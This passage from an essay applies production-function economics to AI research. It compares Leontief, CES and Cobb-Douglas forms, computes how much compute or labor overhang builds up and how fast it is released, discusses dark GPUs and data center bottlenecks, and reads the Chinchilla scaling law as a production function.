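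L = [βH^μ + (1−β)M^μ]^(1/μ)

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here β is the weight on human labor, and μ determines σ between people and AI systems, just as ρ determines σ between compute and all labor. Whitfill and Wu count AI labor in human units and add it to the staff, which is the special case μ = 1. *The Economics of p(doom)* likewise groups people and machines under "software" before combining software with hardware.

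Suppose human labor, AI labor and compute all start at 1 and all the weights are 0.5. Human and AI labor are substitutes with σ = 2, and combined labor and compute are complements with σ = 0.5. If AI labor grows a hundredfold, combined labor rises to about 30, but output rises only to 1.94 because it cannot exceed 2 while compute is fixed. If compute then grows tenfold, output rises to about 15.

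The nesting could instead treat AI labor and compute as substitutes, perhaps because AI systems can predict the results of many experiments instead of running them. The complement to both would then be the work that only people can do, such as deciding what matters or approving large runs. With the same numbers, a hundredfold increase in AI labor again takes output to 1.94, but ten times the compute now raises it only to 1.95. To get to 15, the laboratory needs ten times the people.

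The two laboratories look identical until someone tries to relieve the bottleneck. We can't identify the right nesting from an estimate of σ between compute and labor. Data from before AI did any research don't help either, because M was zero. We have to choose the nesting by reasoning about how the work gets done.

### Why σ depends on the time span and the level of aggregation

The right form depends on how long a period the function describes and how much activity it adds together. Within a single afternoon, a laboratory's compute and staff are hard to substitute for each other, because the queued experiments need a certain number of chips and idle researchers can do little to change that. Over a year, the laboratory can redesign its experiments. Across a whole field, work can also move from compute-intensive projects to ones that need little compute.

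In a classic 1955 result on aggregation, Houthakker showed that many firms with Leontief techniques can together have a Cobb-Douglas production function. Each firm in his model has limited capacity, and the amounts of the inputs that firms need per unit of output follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a value falls as a power of that value. No firm can substitute between inputs, but if labor becomes expensive, the firms that use the most labor per unit of output stop producing first, so the industry as a whole uses less labor relative to other inputs.

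Jones (2004; journal version 2005), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, got a similar result for a single firm. He treats each production technique as an idea suited to a particular ratio of capital to labor, so a firm that wants to use a very different ratio needs a different idea. He calls the production function of one technique *local* and assumes that its σ is below 1. The *global* production function gives the most a firm can produce using any of the techniques it knows.

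A simple case shows how this works. Suppose each technique is Leontief and produces min(pK, qL), where p is output per unit of compute and q is output per unit of labor. (Jones's inputs are capital and labor, but the algebra is the same.) Past research has produced a menu of techniques along the curve p = Nq^(−η). N is the amount of past research, and η describes how much productivity of one kind the laboratory gives up to get more of the other. The best technique leaves neither input idle, so pK = qL. Substituting the menu for p gives q^(1+η) = NK/L, and output, which is qL, becomes

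Y = (NK)^θ L^(1−θ), where θ = 1/(1+η).

A laboratory can have a Cobb-Douglas production function, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, even if every technique it chooses from is Leontief, with a σ of 0.

The result depends on the shape of the menu of techniques, and Jones shows that a menu of this kind arises, on average, if the productivities of new ideas come from Pareto distributions. He also simulated a version with less rigid techniques (σ = 0.5 for each) and about 500 ideas available in each run. The theory predicted that one percent more capital per worker would raise output per worker by one-third of a percent. Across 1,000 simulated cases, the figure was 0.325 percent, with a standard error of 0.006.

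Some indirect evidence supports Pareto distributions of ideas. Jones cites a study of German and American patents that found a Pareto distribution accurately describes the most valuable patents, but a lognormal distribution, which has fewer extreme values, seems to fit the full range better. He also relies on Samuel Kortum's theoretical argument that steady exponential growth requires the best ideas to follow a Pareto distribution. Neither the study nor the argument bears directly on experimental methods in machine learning.

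Jones distinguishes between one technique and many, though people sometimes read him as saying that σ is higher in the long run than in the short run. In a footnote, he contrasts his approach with models that distinguish the short run from the long run. The two distinctions are related because finding and adopting a new technique takes time. If researchers can find ways to learn from smaller experiments, or to get more out of each result, σ over several years could be well above σ over a week.

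This is probably the best theoretical reason to doubt a hard compute bottleneck, but Jones's simulation only used ratios of capital to labor within the range that the known techniques covered. Beyond that, a firm can use only the technique at the edge of the range, which has a low σ. If AI systems multiply research labor by a thousand in a short time, laboratories will have far more labor per chip than anyone has had reason to plan for, and good techniques for that ratio may not exist yet. The new labor could look for them, but whether it would find them quickly without many experiments is more or less the original question of whether compute is a bottleneck.

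Capital and labor appear to have σ below 1 even in whole economies, which have had a very long time to find ways to substitute one for the other. Trammell and Korinek report that estimates from various places and periods put ρ substantially below 0. They also point out that σ needn't be constant. Capital and labor might be easy to substitute when labor is more abundant and hard when capital is, or the reverse, and σ might also change over time. CES assumes that σ is constant, and this assumption matters most when extrapolating far beyond the data.

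### Forms that economists have assumed for AI research

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) makes the most explicit case for Cobb-Douglas. It tries to explain why computing resources have doubled roughly every two years, but AI publications and patents only every ten. In its production function, K is the stock of computing in the United States, L is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts, and the exponent on K is 0.2. With that exponent, doubling computing every two years doubles output every ten, even with no growth in labor.

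They justify the form in two ways. Citing Houthakker and Jones, they say it can emerge from plausible assumptions about smaller units. Failing that, it is a convenient way of combining inputs, with reasonable economic properties. The 0.2 doesn't come from fitting the curve to AI progress. In competitive markets with a Cobb-Douglas function, each input's exponent equals its share of income, so Douglas and Verstyuk took the share of value added that goes to employees in the American research and development industry, about 80 percent, and assigned the remainder to computing. They consider 0.2 an upper bound, because that remainder also pays for other things, such as energy. (They note that it resembles the exponents in scaling laws for training, though those describe a different relationship.)

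Douglas and Verstyuk had only the overall level of each curve left to fit, yet their model explains between 66 and 93 percent of the variation in six measures of progress, including patents, chess ratings and image classification. This is impressive for such a simple formula, but it is weak evidence about σ, because series that rise steadily for decades tend to fit one another well. They compare their model with output that doubles every two years, and a CES function with σ below 1 might beat that too. Machine learning benchmarks have also improved much faster than publications, doubling every two and a half to three years. They suspect that this is partly because AI's share of all computing has grown, whereas their model holds it constant. Nvidia's revenue rose from 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022.

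Computing's share of research costs could in principle test the Cobb-Douglas form. Over five decades, a doubling every two years multiplies computing by about 33 million. With that much growth, the share should have collapsed if σ were well below 1, and risen to take up most of the budget if σ were well above 1. A stable share would be good evidence for Cobb-Douglas. But Douglas and Verstyuk calculate their exponent from a single year, 2017, and for an industry that includes all kinds of research. At an AI laboratory that spends more on chips than on salaries, the same method would give an exponent above 0.5.

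The choice of functional form matters far more than the choice of exponent. If compute has a weight of 0.2 and labor 0.8, a thousandfold increase in labor with compute held fixed raises output about 250-fold under Cobb-Douglas. Under a CES function with the same weights and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, the increase is slightly less than 5-fold.

According to Trammell and Korinek, Besiroglu and colleagues (2023) used Cobb-Douglas in work on how deep learning automates computer vision research. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) used a CES function of labor and capital for research in general. They concentrated on cases where substitution is difficult, partly because with easy substitution researchers aren't necessary and capital accumulation is enough to make growth explode. Trammell and Korinek object to this way of choosing, which they attribute to a norm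 among economists of considering only models in which long-run growth is roughly constant, as it has been in industrialized countries for two centuries. Their objection seems right, since an unwelcome prediction isn't evidence about how well capital can replace researchers, but it doesn't show that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is high.

Whitfill and Wu use a CES function and try to estimate σ from data on AI companies. This is more cautious than assuming Leontief or Cobb-Douglas, because the estimate can still support either form if it is right. It does assume a constant σ and one particular nesting. Cunningham and colleagues don't commit to any form, but calculating the speed of automated research requires one.

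## Calculating how much slack builds up and how suddenly it is released

Suppose AI systems multiply a laboratory's research labor by a hundred while its research compute stays the same, and a few years later its compute also rises a hundredfold. With constant returns to scale, every form of production function gives the same hundredfold gain in research effort once both inputs have risen. The form determines how much of that gain comes when labor rises and how much comes only after compute does.

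### A hundredfold example

Let both inputs start at 1, with equal weights in the CES formula, so that output starts at 1 as well. When labor (L) has risen to 100 and compute (K) is still 1, output is

Y = [0.5 + 0.5 × 100^ρ]^(1/ρ).

If ρ is −1, then 100^ρ is 0.01, the bracket comes to 0.505, and output is 1/0.505, or 1.98. Compute then jumps to 100, an increase in the scarce input that we call the *relief*. Both inputs are now 100 times their starting amounts, so output is 100 at any value of ρ.

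| Form | σ | Output before relief | Output after relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leontief | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| CES, ρ = −1 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 100 |
| CES, ρ = −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 100 |
| CES, ρ = −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 100 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| CES, ρ = 0.5 | 2 | 30 | 100 |
| Perfect substitutes | Infinite | 50.5 | 100 |

The value −0.4 comes from a study of American manufacturing that skeptics have applied to AI research. The value −0.2 is the lower end of the range that Forethought considers most likely for AI research.

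With ρ at −1, output roughly doubles when the labor arrives and then rises 50.5-fold when the compute does. If the two inputs are perfect substitutes, output rises 50.5-fold first and then roughly doubles. These figures use equal weights for convenience, and other weights would change them. If compute's weight is 0.2 and ρ is −1, output reaches 4.8 when the labor arrives and then rises 21-fold when the compute does. The same example describes Sandberg's hardware overhang if L stands for chips and K for algorithms.

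A hundredfold imbalance is plausible in AI. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and staff 2.5-fold, the middle of the ranges given earlier, compute per person grows 1.8-fold a year and increases a hundredfold in about eight years. In the wider economy, such gaps open far more slowly. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026; preliminary draft) finds that the productivity of capital in individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of labor. At three points a year, a hundredfold gap takes about 150 years to open.

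### How much of the jump comes from the overhang

A hundred times the compute would also have helped a laboratory with its original staff, so a large gain from relief doesn't by itself show that there was an overhang. The overhang's own effect is the gain from relief with labor at 100, divided by the gain from the same relief with labor at 1.

| Form | Gain from relief with labor at 100 | Gain from relief with labor at 1 | Ratio |
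|---|---|---|---|
| Leontief | 100-fold | None | 100 |
| CES, ρ = −1 | 50.5-fold | 1.98-fold | 25.5 |
| CES, ρ = −0.4 | 26-fold | 3.9-fold | 6.5 |
| CES, ρ = −0.2 | 17-fold | 6.0-fold | 2.8 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 10-fold | 10-fold | 1 |
| CES, ρ = 0.5 | 3.3-fold | 30-fold | 0.11 |
| Perfect substitutes | 1.98-fold | 50.5-fold | 0.04 |

Under Cobb-Douglas, the laboratory gets a tenfold jump with or without the extra labor. The jump is larger in absolute terms with the extra labor (from 10 to 100 instead of from 1 to 10), which is why people see an overhang that the Cobb-Douglas form doesn't imply. With substitutes, the accumulated labor makes the additional compute less valuable, since the labor has already done much of what the compute would have done.

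The sign of this effect follows from the CES formula. Differentiating ln Y with respect to ln K gives the elasticity of output with respect to compute:

ε_K = αK^ρ / [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ].

Labor's elasticity, ε_L, is 1 − ε_K. To see how ε_K changes as labor grows, write it as

ε_K = 1/(1+R), where R = [(1−α)/α](L/K)^ρ.

One percent more labor raises R by ρ percent, so the derivative of ε_K with respect to ln L is −ρR/(1+R)². Since 1/(1+R) is ε_K and R/(1+R) is ε_L, this equals −ρε_Kε_L. And since σ = 1/(1−ρ), −ρ is the same as (1−σ)/σ. The cross-effect is therefore

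∂²ln Y / (∂ln K ∂ln L) = [(1−σ)/σ] ε_K ε_L.

The expression is positive for complements, zero for Cobb-Douglas and negative for substitutes. It also holds for any two-input function with constant returns to scale, as long as σ is evaluated at the point in question.

At the start of the example both elasticities are 0.5, so with ρ at −1 the cross-effect is 0.25. Doubling labor raises compute's elasticity from 0.5 to 0.67, and by the time labor reaches 100 it is 0.99. One percent more compute then raises output by nearly one percent, which is the upper limit under constant returns to scale. Adding still more labor hardly makes the release any steeper, but it makes the release last longer because compute can rise further before labor becomes the scarce input.

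The value of σ is the same on any scale that ranks outputs identically, but the cross-effect depends on the scale. The calculation needs a scale on which doubling all the inputs doubles output, or a power of such a scale. Taking a power multiplies the cross-effect by a constant and doesn't change its sign. An index like the ECI rises by roughly equal steps when effective compute is multiplied by equal factors, so the comparison should use gains in points, not percentages.

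If Forethought's range for ρ is right, a hundredfold larger stock of research labor would multiply the effect of a hundredfold increase in compute by between 1 and 2.8. That is a modest overhang, and most of the jump would come from the new compute.

### Idle input and nearly idle input

With the Leontief form, the laboratory in the example could send 99 of its 100 units of labor home and lose nothing. This is slack in the strict sense, and no other form in the tables has it. In the CES form, labor's marginal product is

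(1−α)(Y/L)^(1−ρ),

which is above zero for any finite ρ. It starts at 0.5 in the example. Once labor reaches 100, it has fallen to 0.05 under Cobb-Douglas, to 0.005 with ρ at −0.4 and to 0.0002 with ρ at −1.

Whether such small numbers count as slack in the loose sense depends on the threshold chosen. A more practical measure is how much labor the laboratory could lose before its output fell by five percent. It could lose 84 percent with ρ at −1, but only 30 percent with ρ at −0.4 and about 10 percent under Cobb-Douglas. Most of the labor in this example is therefore still useful at a ρ of −0.4, even though that value is supposed to limit how much labor alone can speed up research.

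Chips without electricity come closest to strict slack. A rack of Nvidia's GB300 system holds 72 processors and needs up to 142 kilowatts, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*. A gigawatt therefore runs about 7,000 racks at full load, or some 500,000 processors, before any power goes to cooling the building. Once a site's power is fully in use, another rack adds nothing. (Over a longer period there is some room for substitution, because the operator can replace older chips with new ones that do more work per watt.)

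Singh (2026), in *Explained*, uses the term "dark GPUs" for such chips, which a company has bought but can't switch on or use fully. Her example is Amazon. According to internal emails that Business Insider reviewed, its cloud division expected about $5 billion of GB300 racks in August 2026 and around $3 billion a month after that, while some of its data centers lacked the power to run them. Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026) adds that some sites had floor space for more racks but no electricity, and that at least one team saw no clear way to move its incoming racks into data centers.

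The size of this stock is uncertain. IBTimes UK points out that the emails don't show that all the incoming systems are idle, and Amazon told Business Insider that keeping finished hardware near its future site is good practice. Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI boom, estimates that $200 billion to $300 billion of chips are in storage or without power across the industry, which would be an enormous overhang if true.

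### A jump in level and a change in growth rate

All the forms above are continuous, so a small enough change in an input makes only a small change in output. This is true even of the Leontief form, which has a corner but no gap. Slack therefore can't produce a jump by itself, and it is released only as suddenly as the bottleneck is relieved. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reaches a similar conclusion without algebra: the ease of copying software onto many machines may amplify an existing discontinuity, but it is hard to see how it could introduce one.

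A *jump in level* is a step in the graph of output over time. A *change in growth rate* is a bend in it. With constant returns to scale, the growth rates (g, in logarithms) obey

g_Y = ε_K g_K + ε_L g_L.

The two elasticities add up to 1, so output's growth rate is a weighted average of the inputs' growth rates and can't exceed the faster of them. A large stock of labor shifts the weight toward compute, but output can't grow faster than compute during the release, however much slack has built up.

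If compute grows tenfold a year from 1 instead of jumping, while labor stays at 100, Leontief output rises from 1 to 10 after one year and 100 after two, then stops growing because labor has become the scarce input. Over the same two years, output rises from 1.98 to 18 and then 100 with ρ at −1, and from 10 to 32 and then 100 under Cobb-Douglas. The slack is released over two years rather than in a jump, though someone who looked only at the beginning and the end might well report a jump.

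Under Leontief, a hundredfold slack takes ln 100 / ln g years to release, where g is now the factor by which the scarce input grows each year. If algorithms are the scarce input, the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list range from 1.5-fold a year (pretraining at small scale), which implies about 11 years, to tenfold (all training methods together), which implies two. At threefold a year, the release takes 4.2 years. Moving chips between uses can release slack faster. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research compute used for internal coding would release all of it in six months, if that were the scarce input. If the scarce input instead grows in steps of ten percent, it takes about 48 steps to reach a hundredfold increase, and under Leontief each step raises output by ten percent.

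The gap closes only if the scarce input grows faster than the abundant one. Suppose compute is a hundredfold behind labor when the shortage eases. If both then grow tenfold a year, the gap stays the same and the stock is never released. If compute grows tenfold a year and labor fourfold, compute catches up in five years.

When a jump is measured in years of past progress, as AI Impacts does, its size depends on which past years set the rate. Suppose both inputs grew tenfold a year until compute stalled for two years and then returned at once to its old path. Leontief output would be flat for two years and then suddenly rise a hundredfold. That jump equals infinitely many years of progress at the rate of the two flat years, but none relative to the earlier trend, because under constant returns the released slack only brings output back to that trend.

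The overnight version also assumes that a laboratory can use its accumulated inputs well from the first day. In these formulas output depends only on current inputs, so a laboratory that has practiced for two years has no advantage over one that has waited for two years with the same inputs. *Cruxes for overhang*, an AI Impacts post about limits on training compute, contrasts a simple model in which a laboratory that pauses catches up with where it would have been and another in which it resumes at its old rate and stays behind by the length of the pause. The post places the truth somewhere in between, partly because a training run of 10^28 operations would go better if the laboratory had done one a tenth that size a year earlier. It adds that rapid catch-up requires the limit to end suddenly, because if the limit rose gradually, laboratories would also put their accumulated inputs to use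 gradually.

### The next shortage

With more than two inputs, increasing the scarcest one raises output only until the next scarcest becomes the limit. In a Leontief function with three inputs at 1, 5 and 100, output is 1. If the first input jumps to 100, output rises to 5, limited by the second input, and 95 units of each of the other two inputs go unused. Raising output to 100 also requires a twentyfold increase in the second input.

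The choice of functional form also matters much less when a second input becomes the bottleneck soon after the first shortage eases. For example, a CES function could give the three inputs equal weights, with the first rising from 1 to 100 as before.

| Form | Output before relief | Output after relief | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leontief | 1 | 5 | 5-fold |
| CES, ρ = −1 | 2.5 | 13.6 | 5.5-fold |
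| CES, ρ = −0.4 | 4.2 | 24 | 5.7-fold |
| Cobb-Douglas | 7.9 | 37 | 4.6-fold |

With two inputs, the gain from relieving the bottleneck ranged from tenfold under Cobb-Douglas to a hundredfold under Leontief. Here it is about fivefold in every row. For predicting a jump in this situation, looking for the second bottleneck is more useful than debating the value of σ.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a version of this within algorithms. AI systems will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose training needs two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes the second a hundred times as efficient without improving the first. Total compute falls only from 1 to 0.505, so overall efficiency rises 1.98-fold. This is exactly the CES function with ρ at −1, because the compute used by the two processes adds up. Cunningham and colleagues call the result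 a "growth spurt", which stalls unless AI also begins to improve the first process. A hundredfold improvement there would then raise efficiency another 50.5-fold, because the second process already uses so little compute.

Some inputs can't rise that far. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If a laboratory's kernels already reach half of what the chip allows, their efficiency can at most double. When an input like this is binding, raising it can release at most a twofold gain, even if the laboratory has built up a hundredfold stock of everything else.

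The data center shortage is a chain of this kind. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast reported by TechRadar that his problem was no longer the supply of chips but the lack of "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power for the chips. Electricity alone wouldn't be enough, because construction workers can be scarce too. Infobae reports that an Amazon infrastructure manager told his team that plumbers and electricians were so scarce in West Texas that the company would have to build housing for construction workers for the two or three years a project takes. TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* lists memory and storage chips, grid connections and local opposition as further obstacles, and reports that only 5 of the 12 to 16 gigawatts planned are under construction. Because different sites are waiting for different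 things, the stored chips will probably come into use building by building.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) likewise argues that economy-wide growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the economy's weak links, so the large gains come late. A note published by METR (2026), written by two of the researchers behind the Cunningham model, lists data, training compute, inference compute and experiments as possible bottlenecks in AI research that could stall an acceleration. The two researchers don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

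### Whether a laboratory would let slack build up

One objection is that someone has to pay for the abundant input. A laboratory that expects a lasting shortage of compute will stop hiring researchers who couldn't run their experiments, and one that expects a lasting shortage of good algorithms will stop buying chips.

The objection is strongest where the overhang would be largest. If the two inputs cost the same per unit at the start, the laboratory in the example ends up paying for 100 units of labor and one of compute, and with ρ = −1, its output is 1.98. Splitting the same money evenly would have bought 50.5 units of each and produced an output of 50.5. If that much compute was not for sale, the laboratory could have bought far less labor, saving most of the money and losing very little output.

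In the model that Whitfill and Wu use, the ratio of the two inputs changes in proportion to their relative price raised to the power σ. A laboratory will therefore choose a hundredfold imbalance only if the price of the abundant input, relative to the scarce one, falls by a factor of 100^(1/σ). That factor is 100 under Cobb-Douglas, about 630 when ρ is −0.4, and 10,000 when ρ is −1. In the Leontief case, no fall in price is large enough.

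AI labor is especially easy to rebalance because it runs on the same chips as the experiments. If thousands of AI researchers are waiting for results, the lab can shut most of them down and use their chips for experiments.

Demand also affects how fast an input improves. *Hardware overhang* assumes that chips keep getting better while AI does not, but *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* observes that AI is one of the main markets for graphics processors and the only one for Google's TPU chips. A pause in AI would therefore slow progress in its most important input.

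Even so, slack can persist. Chips last for years, and a company that learns of a shortage after taking delivery can only stop ordering more. A company that knows about a shortage may also keep buying if it expects the shortage to end soon. IBTimes UK explains that a company that waits until a data center is ready may miss its delivery window for scarce hardware. Amazon apparently knew about its power shortage and kept taking racks. Stored chips age, however, which gives companies a reason to limit their stockpiles. According to Wccftech, Nadella was reluctant to buy too much of any one generation of Nvidia's processors.

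An input can also pile up because people make it for other reasons. Jet engines kept improving through a long pause in the land speed record because almost none of the demand for them came from fast cars. Similarly, most of the text on the internet wasn't written to train language models, and people would have kept writing it even if nobody had known how to use it for that. Computers that could be diverted to AI, which are part of AI Impacts' definition of hardware overhang, are another example, though a weaker one now than in 2010 because AI companies make up such a large part of the market for advanced chips.

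The remaining possibility is a breakthrough nobody foresaw. A laboratory that minimizes its costs has no idle chips, but if computing has become very cheap, it may sensibly own a great many chips that each contribute very little. With σ at 0.5, a 10,000-fold fall in the relative price of computing is enough to justify a hundredfold imbalance, and the price has fallen by more than that over several decades. An unforeseen better algorithm then makes all those chips more productive at once. Before the breakthrough, this overhang would be very hard to see, because the chips would all be running the best programs anyone had.

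## Applying the forms to model training: parameters, data, compute and algorithms

Production functions for AI are easiest to estimate in model training, because researchers can vary the inputs and measure the result. They have trained hundreds of small language models this way and fitted formulas called *scaling laws* to the results. A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size, measured in *parameters* (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and the amount of text it learns from, measured in *tokens* (words or pieces of words).

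### The Chinchilla law as a production function

The best-known scaling law comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who published it in 2022 and trained a model called Chinchilla to test it. Their formula is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D are, and the other two terms together are the *reducible loss*. E and A are fitted constants here, not research compute and algorithmic efficiency. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the 2022 estimates as A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

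Low loss is the output of this production function, and parameters and data are its inputs. To find σ, let p = αA/N^α and q = βB/D^β. These measure how much the loss falls for a given small percentage increase in parameters and in data. A laboratory can therefore give up q percent of its parameters, add p percent to its data and keep the same loss, as long as both changes are tiny. This affects two ratios:

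- The ratio of data to parameters rises by p + q percent.
- The marginal product of parameters rises by (1+α)q percent and that of data falls by (1+β)p percent, so their ratio rises by (1+α)q + (1+β)p percent.

Dividing the first change by the second gives

σ = (p + q) / [(1+α)q + (1+β)p].

Training takes about 6ND operations, so one percent more parameters costs as much compute as one percent more data. A laboratory that divides its compute in the best way gets the same improvement from either, which means p = q. The formula then simplifies to

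σ = 1 / [1 + (α+β)/2] = 1/1.31 = 0.76.

Parameters and data are mild complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ between 0.75 and 0.78 for any combination of the two. If α and β were equal, raising the reducible loss to the power −1/α would turn it into a quantity that grows with the inputs and follows an ordinary CES function with ρ = −α.

Any positive exponents in the formula put σ below 1, which makes parameters and data complements by construction. Fitting the formula can estimate how strongly they complement each other, but it can't test whether they do. The fitted σ would be below 1 even if the two inputs were nearly perfect substitutes.

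Within that assumption, the estimate is fairly robust. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted the formula to 240 data points and found constants that, taken together, differ significantly from the originals. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) still supports the 2022 advice to increase parameters and data at about the same rate. At the best split, σ depends only on the average of the two exponents. It would be 0.80 with an average of 0.25 and 0.71 with an average of 0.4.

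The fitting procedure can introduce error. According to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), the usual method searches for all five constants at once from a grid of 4,500 starting points and keeps the best result. The grid's limits and spacing are chosen by rules of thumb.

### A hundred times the data

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the 2022 constants, the parameter term of its loss is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, so its reducible loss is 0.247. Training it on 100 times as much data would divide the data term by 3.63 and lower the reducible loss to 0.128, a 1.92-fold improvement.

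Increasing the number of parameters a hundredfold alone lowers the reducible loss from 0.247 to 0.181. The same hundredfold increase in data then lowers it to 0.062, a 2.90-fold improvement. Extra parameters therefore make extra data more valuable, but much less so than under a Leontief form.

| Form | Improvement from 100 times the data | The same, with 100 times the parameters already in place | Ratio |
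|---|---|---|---|
| Leontief | None | 3.95-fold | 3.95 |
| Chinchilla law | 1.92-fold | 2.90-fold | 1.51 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 2.35-fold | 2.35-fold | 1 |

The Leontief row assumes that a model needs exactly 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla, and that increasing both parameters and data a hundredfold gives the same total improvement as under the Chinchilla law. The Cobb-Douglas row uses the law's elasticity at the starting point, where one percent more data lowers the reducible loss by about 0.19 percent.

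The law implies a ceiling on the gains from increasing either input alone. From Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, unlimited data could cut the reducible loss by a factor of only 2.95, and unlimited parameters by a factor of only 1.51. Data is thus the scarcer input at this point, even though Chinchilla was meant to balance the two optimally. By the published constants, the best use of its compute would have been about 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens. This mismatch is a reason not to take the constants too literally, though the better split lowers the reducible loss only from 0.247 to 0.240.

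Data can substitute for parameters quite well, even far from the best split between them. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a hundred times Chinchilla's data takes a hundred times Chinchilla's compute. The best split would reach the same loss with about 59 times Chinchilla's compute, so about 40 percent of the compute is wasted. Under a Leontief function, 99 percent would be wasted, because adding data without adding parameters would not lower the loss. Developers accept some waste in training because a small model trained on a lot of data is cheap to run.

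These calculations extrapolate far beyond the data used to fit the formula. The fitted models had at most about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. A training run on 140 trillion tokens would use about 280 times that much data.

### Compute and data

Training compute (T) is determined by the product of parameters and data, so it isn't a third input alongside them. But a laboratory can have too little or too much data relative to its compute. If it has more text than it can use well, training on the extra text with the same compute would require a smaller model and raise the loss. The surplus is therefore slack in the strict sense, even though parameters and data are only mild complements.

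If a laboratory with Chinchilla's compute trains a model of 32 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens but owns 38 trillion, it gains nothing from the other 35 trillion. When its compute grows a hundredfold, the best split between parameters and data uses all 38 trillion tokens and lowers the reducible loss from 0.240 to 0.118. A laboratory with only 3 trillion tokens would have to put all its new compute into parameters, and its reducible loss would fall only to 0.154. The stored text is a real but modest overhang, since it raises the improvement from 1.56-fold to 2.03-fold.

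Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model the economy in the opposite case, where parameters are so plentiful that only data matters and the loss is approximately 1/D^β. They justify this by noting that compute has grown much faster than the supply of text. They also assume that an AI system's productivity is the inverse of its loss, perhaps raised to some power, which they acknowledge is a substantial assumption. They call AI and data "strong complements", a stronger claim than the Chinchilla law supports. The Chinchilla model itself is some way from their limiting case, because about a third of its reducible loss comes from its limited number of parameters.

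A laboratory that runs out of fresh text can spend extra compute on repeated passes over the text it has. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) models this by replacing D in the Chinchilla law with effective data, U[1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))], where U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of repetitions and R* a fitted constant. As *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains, the first repetitions are worth nearly as much as fresh data, but no number of them can raise effective data above a ceiling, so compute eventually stops substituting for fresh data. Even this ceiling may be too optimistic. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), models with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens overfitted after too many passes, and their loss on new text rose. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) finds that language models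 tolerate more repetition when the dataset is larger, and proves that in linear regression repetition can multiply a dataset's effective size by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of its size. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, proposes a formula that allows for overfitting, in which the cheapest way to train shifts toward less data and more passes as data becomes more expensive.

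### Estimates from image recognition

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, estimated the effects of three inputs at once in *fine-tuning*, in which a company trains a ready-made model further for its own task. They started with a vision model that had learned 500 categories of images and fine-tuned it to recognize others. Their 80 settings combined four numbers of categories (2 to 500), five amounts of data (13 to 1,300 images per category) and four model sizes (7,300 to 87.8 million parameters). They then fitted a Chinchilla-style formula with one term each for data, training steps and model size.

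Li and colleagues report that, for two categories, σ is 0.98 both between data and training steps and between data and model size, which is almost Cobb-Douglas. For 500 categories, both elasticities fall to about 0.69. They conclude that companies can substitute inputs freely for simple tasks but need to expand data, training steps and model size together for complex ones.

The formulas in their appendix don't support these numbers. As printed, they give 1/σ instead of σ, but the published table evidently contains the reciprocals, so this is only a labeling error. A second error, in the signs of the exponents, does affect the results. Terms such as B/D^β in the derivation above shrink as an input grows, but the appendix raises the inputs to positive powers instead of negative ones, so an input that should have little weight can dominate. With the signs corrected, the same fitted constants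 give different elasticities.

| Pair of inputs | 2 categories, published | 2 categories, corrected | 500 categories, published | 500 categories, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and training steps | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Data and model size | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Training steps and model size | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Data and training steps still become harder to substitute as the task gets more complex. For data and model size, most of the difference disappears, and the claim that they are nearly Cobb-Douglas in simple tasks no longer holds. Training steps and model size become slightly easier to substitute.

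Even the corrected values for two categories are doubtful. They apply to a dataset of 100,000 images, whereas the largest two-category experiment used 2,600. The fitted formula also has a negative minimum loss, which is impossible for this kind of loss. As with Chinchilla, the form of the equation keeps σ between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and remark that computer scientists appear to assume implicitly that inputs are complements when they choose such formulas.

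With those reservations, the estimates for language models and image models are similar. Most lie between 0.65 and 0.8, so an imbalance between these inputs makes the more plentiful one less effective, but nearly all of it still helps.

### Two ways for algorithms to enter

The Chinchilla law holds algorithms fixed. A better design for the model or the training process would change its constants. In some cases, this is equivalent to having more of one input. For example, if a new method let a model learn as much from each token as it previously learned from ten, it would lower Chinchilla's reducible loss from 0.247 to 0.169, as ten times the data would. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Anson Ho and coauthors that most algorithmic progress has worked like this, which would make a shortage of data less likely to limit models.

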